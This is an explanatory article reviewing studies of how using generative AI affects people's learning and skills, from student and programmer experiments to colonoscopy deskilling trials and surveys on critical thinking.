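Other experiments have found no loss, or a gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The test had only five questions, so the initial gain amounts to about a third of a question per student.

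The two experiments with students may have had different results because AI replaced different work. In Turkey, students were supposed to learn by solving problems, but GPT Base solved problems for them. The undergraduates with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which probably prepared them well for a test of facts and concepts.

How students used AI also seems to have mattered. Those who mostly asked for explanations still had their test gains a week later. Those who mostly had AI write for them produced better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared when they had to write unaided.

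Fan (2026) reviews these and other experiments in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The results vary widely:

| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 1,222 | Worse performance once AI was gone, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints |
| Barcaui, 2025 | 120 | Scores 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
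| Yizhou Fan and colleagues, 2025 | 117 | Better essays with AI, but no detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | 968 | A large gain when people practised empathic communication and AI assessed and guided them |

The pattern suggests that people learn when they do the thinking and AI responds to it. But Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned the type of assistant but never how much thinking people do with it. Two people can also use the same assistant in opposite ways, as the programmers did.

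Data from outside the laboratory have the same limitation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. Those contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively, or the best programmers may improve regardless of which tools they use.

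More effort is not always better. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which those who received specific feedback from AI had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who received only questions to reflect on. Novices often didn't know what to do with the questions.

These experiments show why leaving the decision to a person doesn't necessarily protect their skill. The students with GPT Base wrote down every answer themselves, and the programmers decided what to submit. In both cases the AI was augmenting people, yet many participants let it do the thinking.

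Good results with an assistant can also hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, could ask AI for help in the middle phase, and then worked alone. They scored higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. In that last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

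### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

Students and novices may fail to gain a skill, which is different from losing one. The best-known evidence of skill loss among experts comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software ran only on certain days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unassisted work before and after it was introduced.

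The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change at the same time may explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez adds season and the mix of patients as possible causes. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

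Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors also still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, which is far more practice than the short spell in each shift that Bainbridge suggested. If AI did cause the fall, regular practice did not prevent it.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

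| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors, neither these doctors nor the experienced ones did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The results are still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points in the experienced doctors' detection rate. AI had not improved that rate, so these doctors may never have relied on it much. The trial makes a general loss of skill look less likely, but it doesn't rule out a loss among doctors who come to depend on the software.

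### Do people think less critically?

In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed people who use generative AI in office and professional work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. The survey recorded only what people said about their own thinking, though news coverage often treated the result as evidence that AI damages people's minds. Shen and Tamkin also note that such surveys can't establish cause.

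Someone who doesn't scrutinise a routine email may be saving effort for something more important. To show that people had lost ability, researchers would have to test their reasoning without AI, before and after months of use. People are also poor judges of what AI does to them, as the Turkish students showed.

### Are all these skills worth keeping?

One reply is that people have always given up skills when machines made them unnecessary. Few people need to do long division by hand, because calculators are reliable and widely available. The argument applies to some of the skills programmers are losing. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of 57 software engineers, respondents said that with AI they did less debugging and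 less breaking down of problems. The paper does not settle whether breaking down a problem is still an important skill for someone directing AI.

The reply doesn't cover the skills needed to check the AI's work. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, argues that people will still need to catch errors and guide the output when AI writes code for high-stakes uses. A programmer can forget the exact name of a command without much harm, but one who can't read code or work out why it fails has to accept the AI's code without checking it.

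People who keep the old skill may still be unable to check an AI system's work. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time if it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. As AI improves, other software may do more of the checking, and people will need to know how to test a system as well as how to do its job.

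People also need to keep skills for emergencies, when the system fails and the work can't wait. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely without it. The case for practice is weaker when the work can safely stop. If an AI booking agent breaks down, the traveller can usually wait until it works again or ask someone for help.

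The hardest skills to assess are those that people build on to learn other skills. A junior programmer may never again need to write simple code, but writing it may be how she learns to judge complicated code. Fan cites economists who have begun to model how automating entry-level work removes the practice that turns juniors into experts. A firm that delegates all its simple code to AI may save money while its senior programmers can still review that code, and discover only when they retire that too few others have learned to review it.
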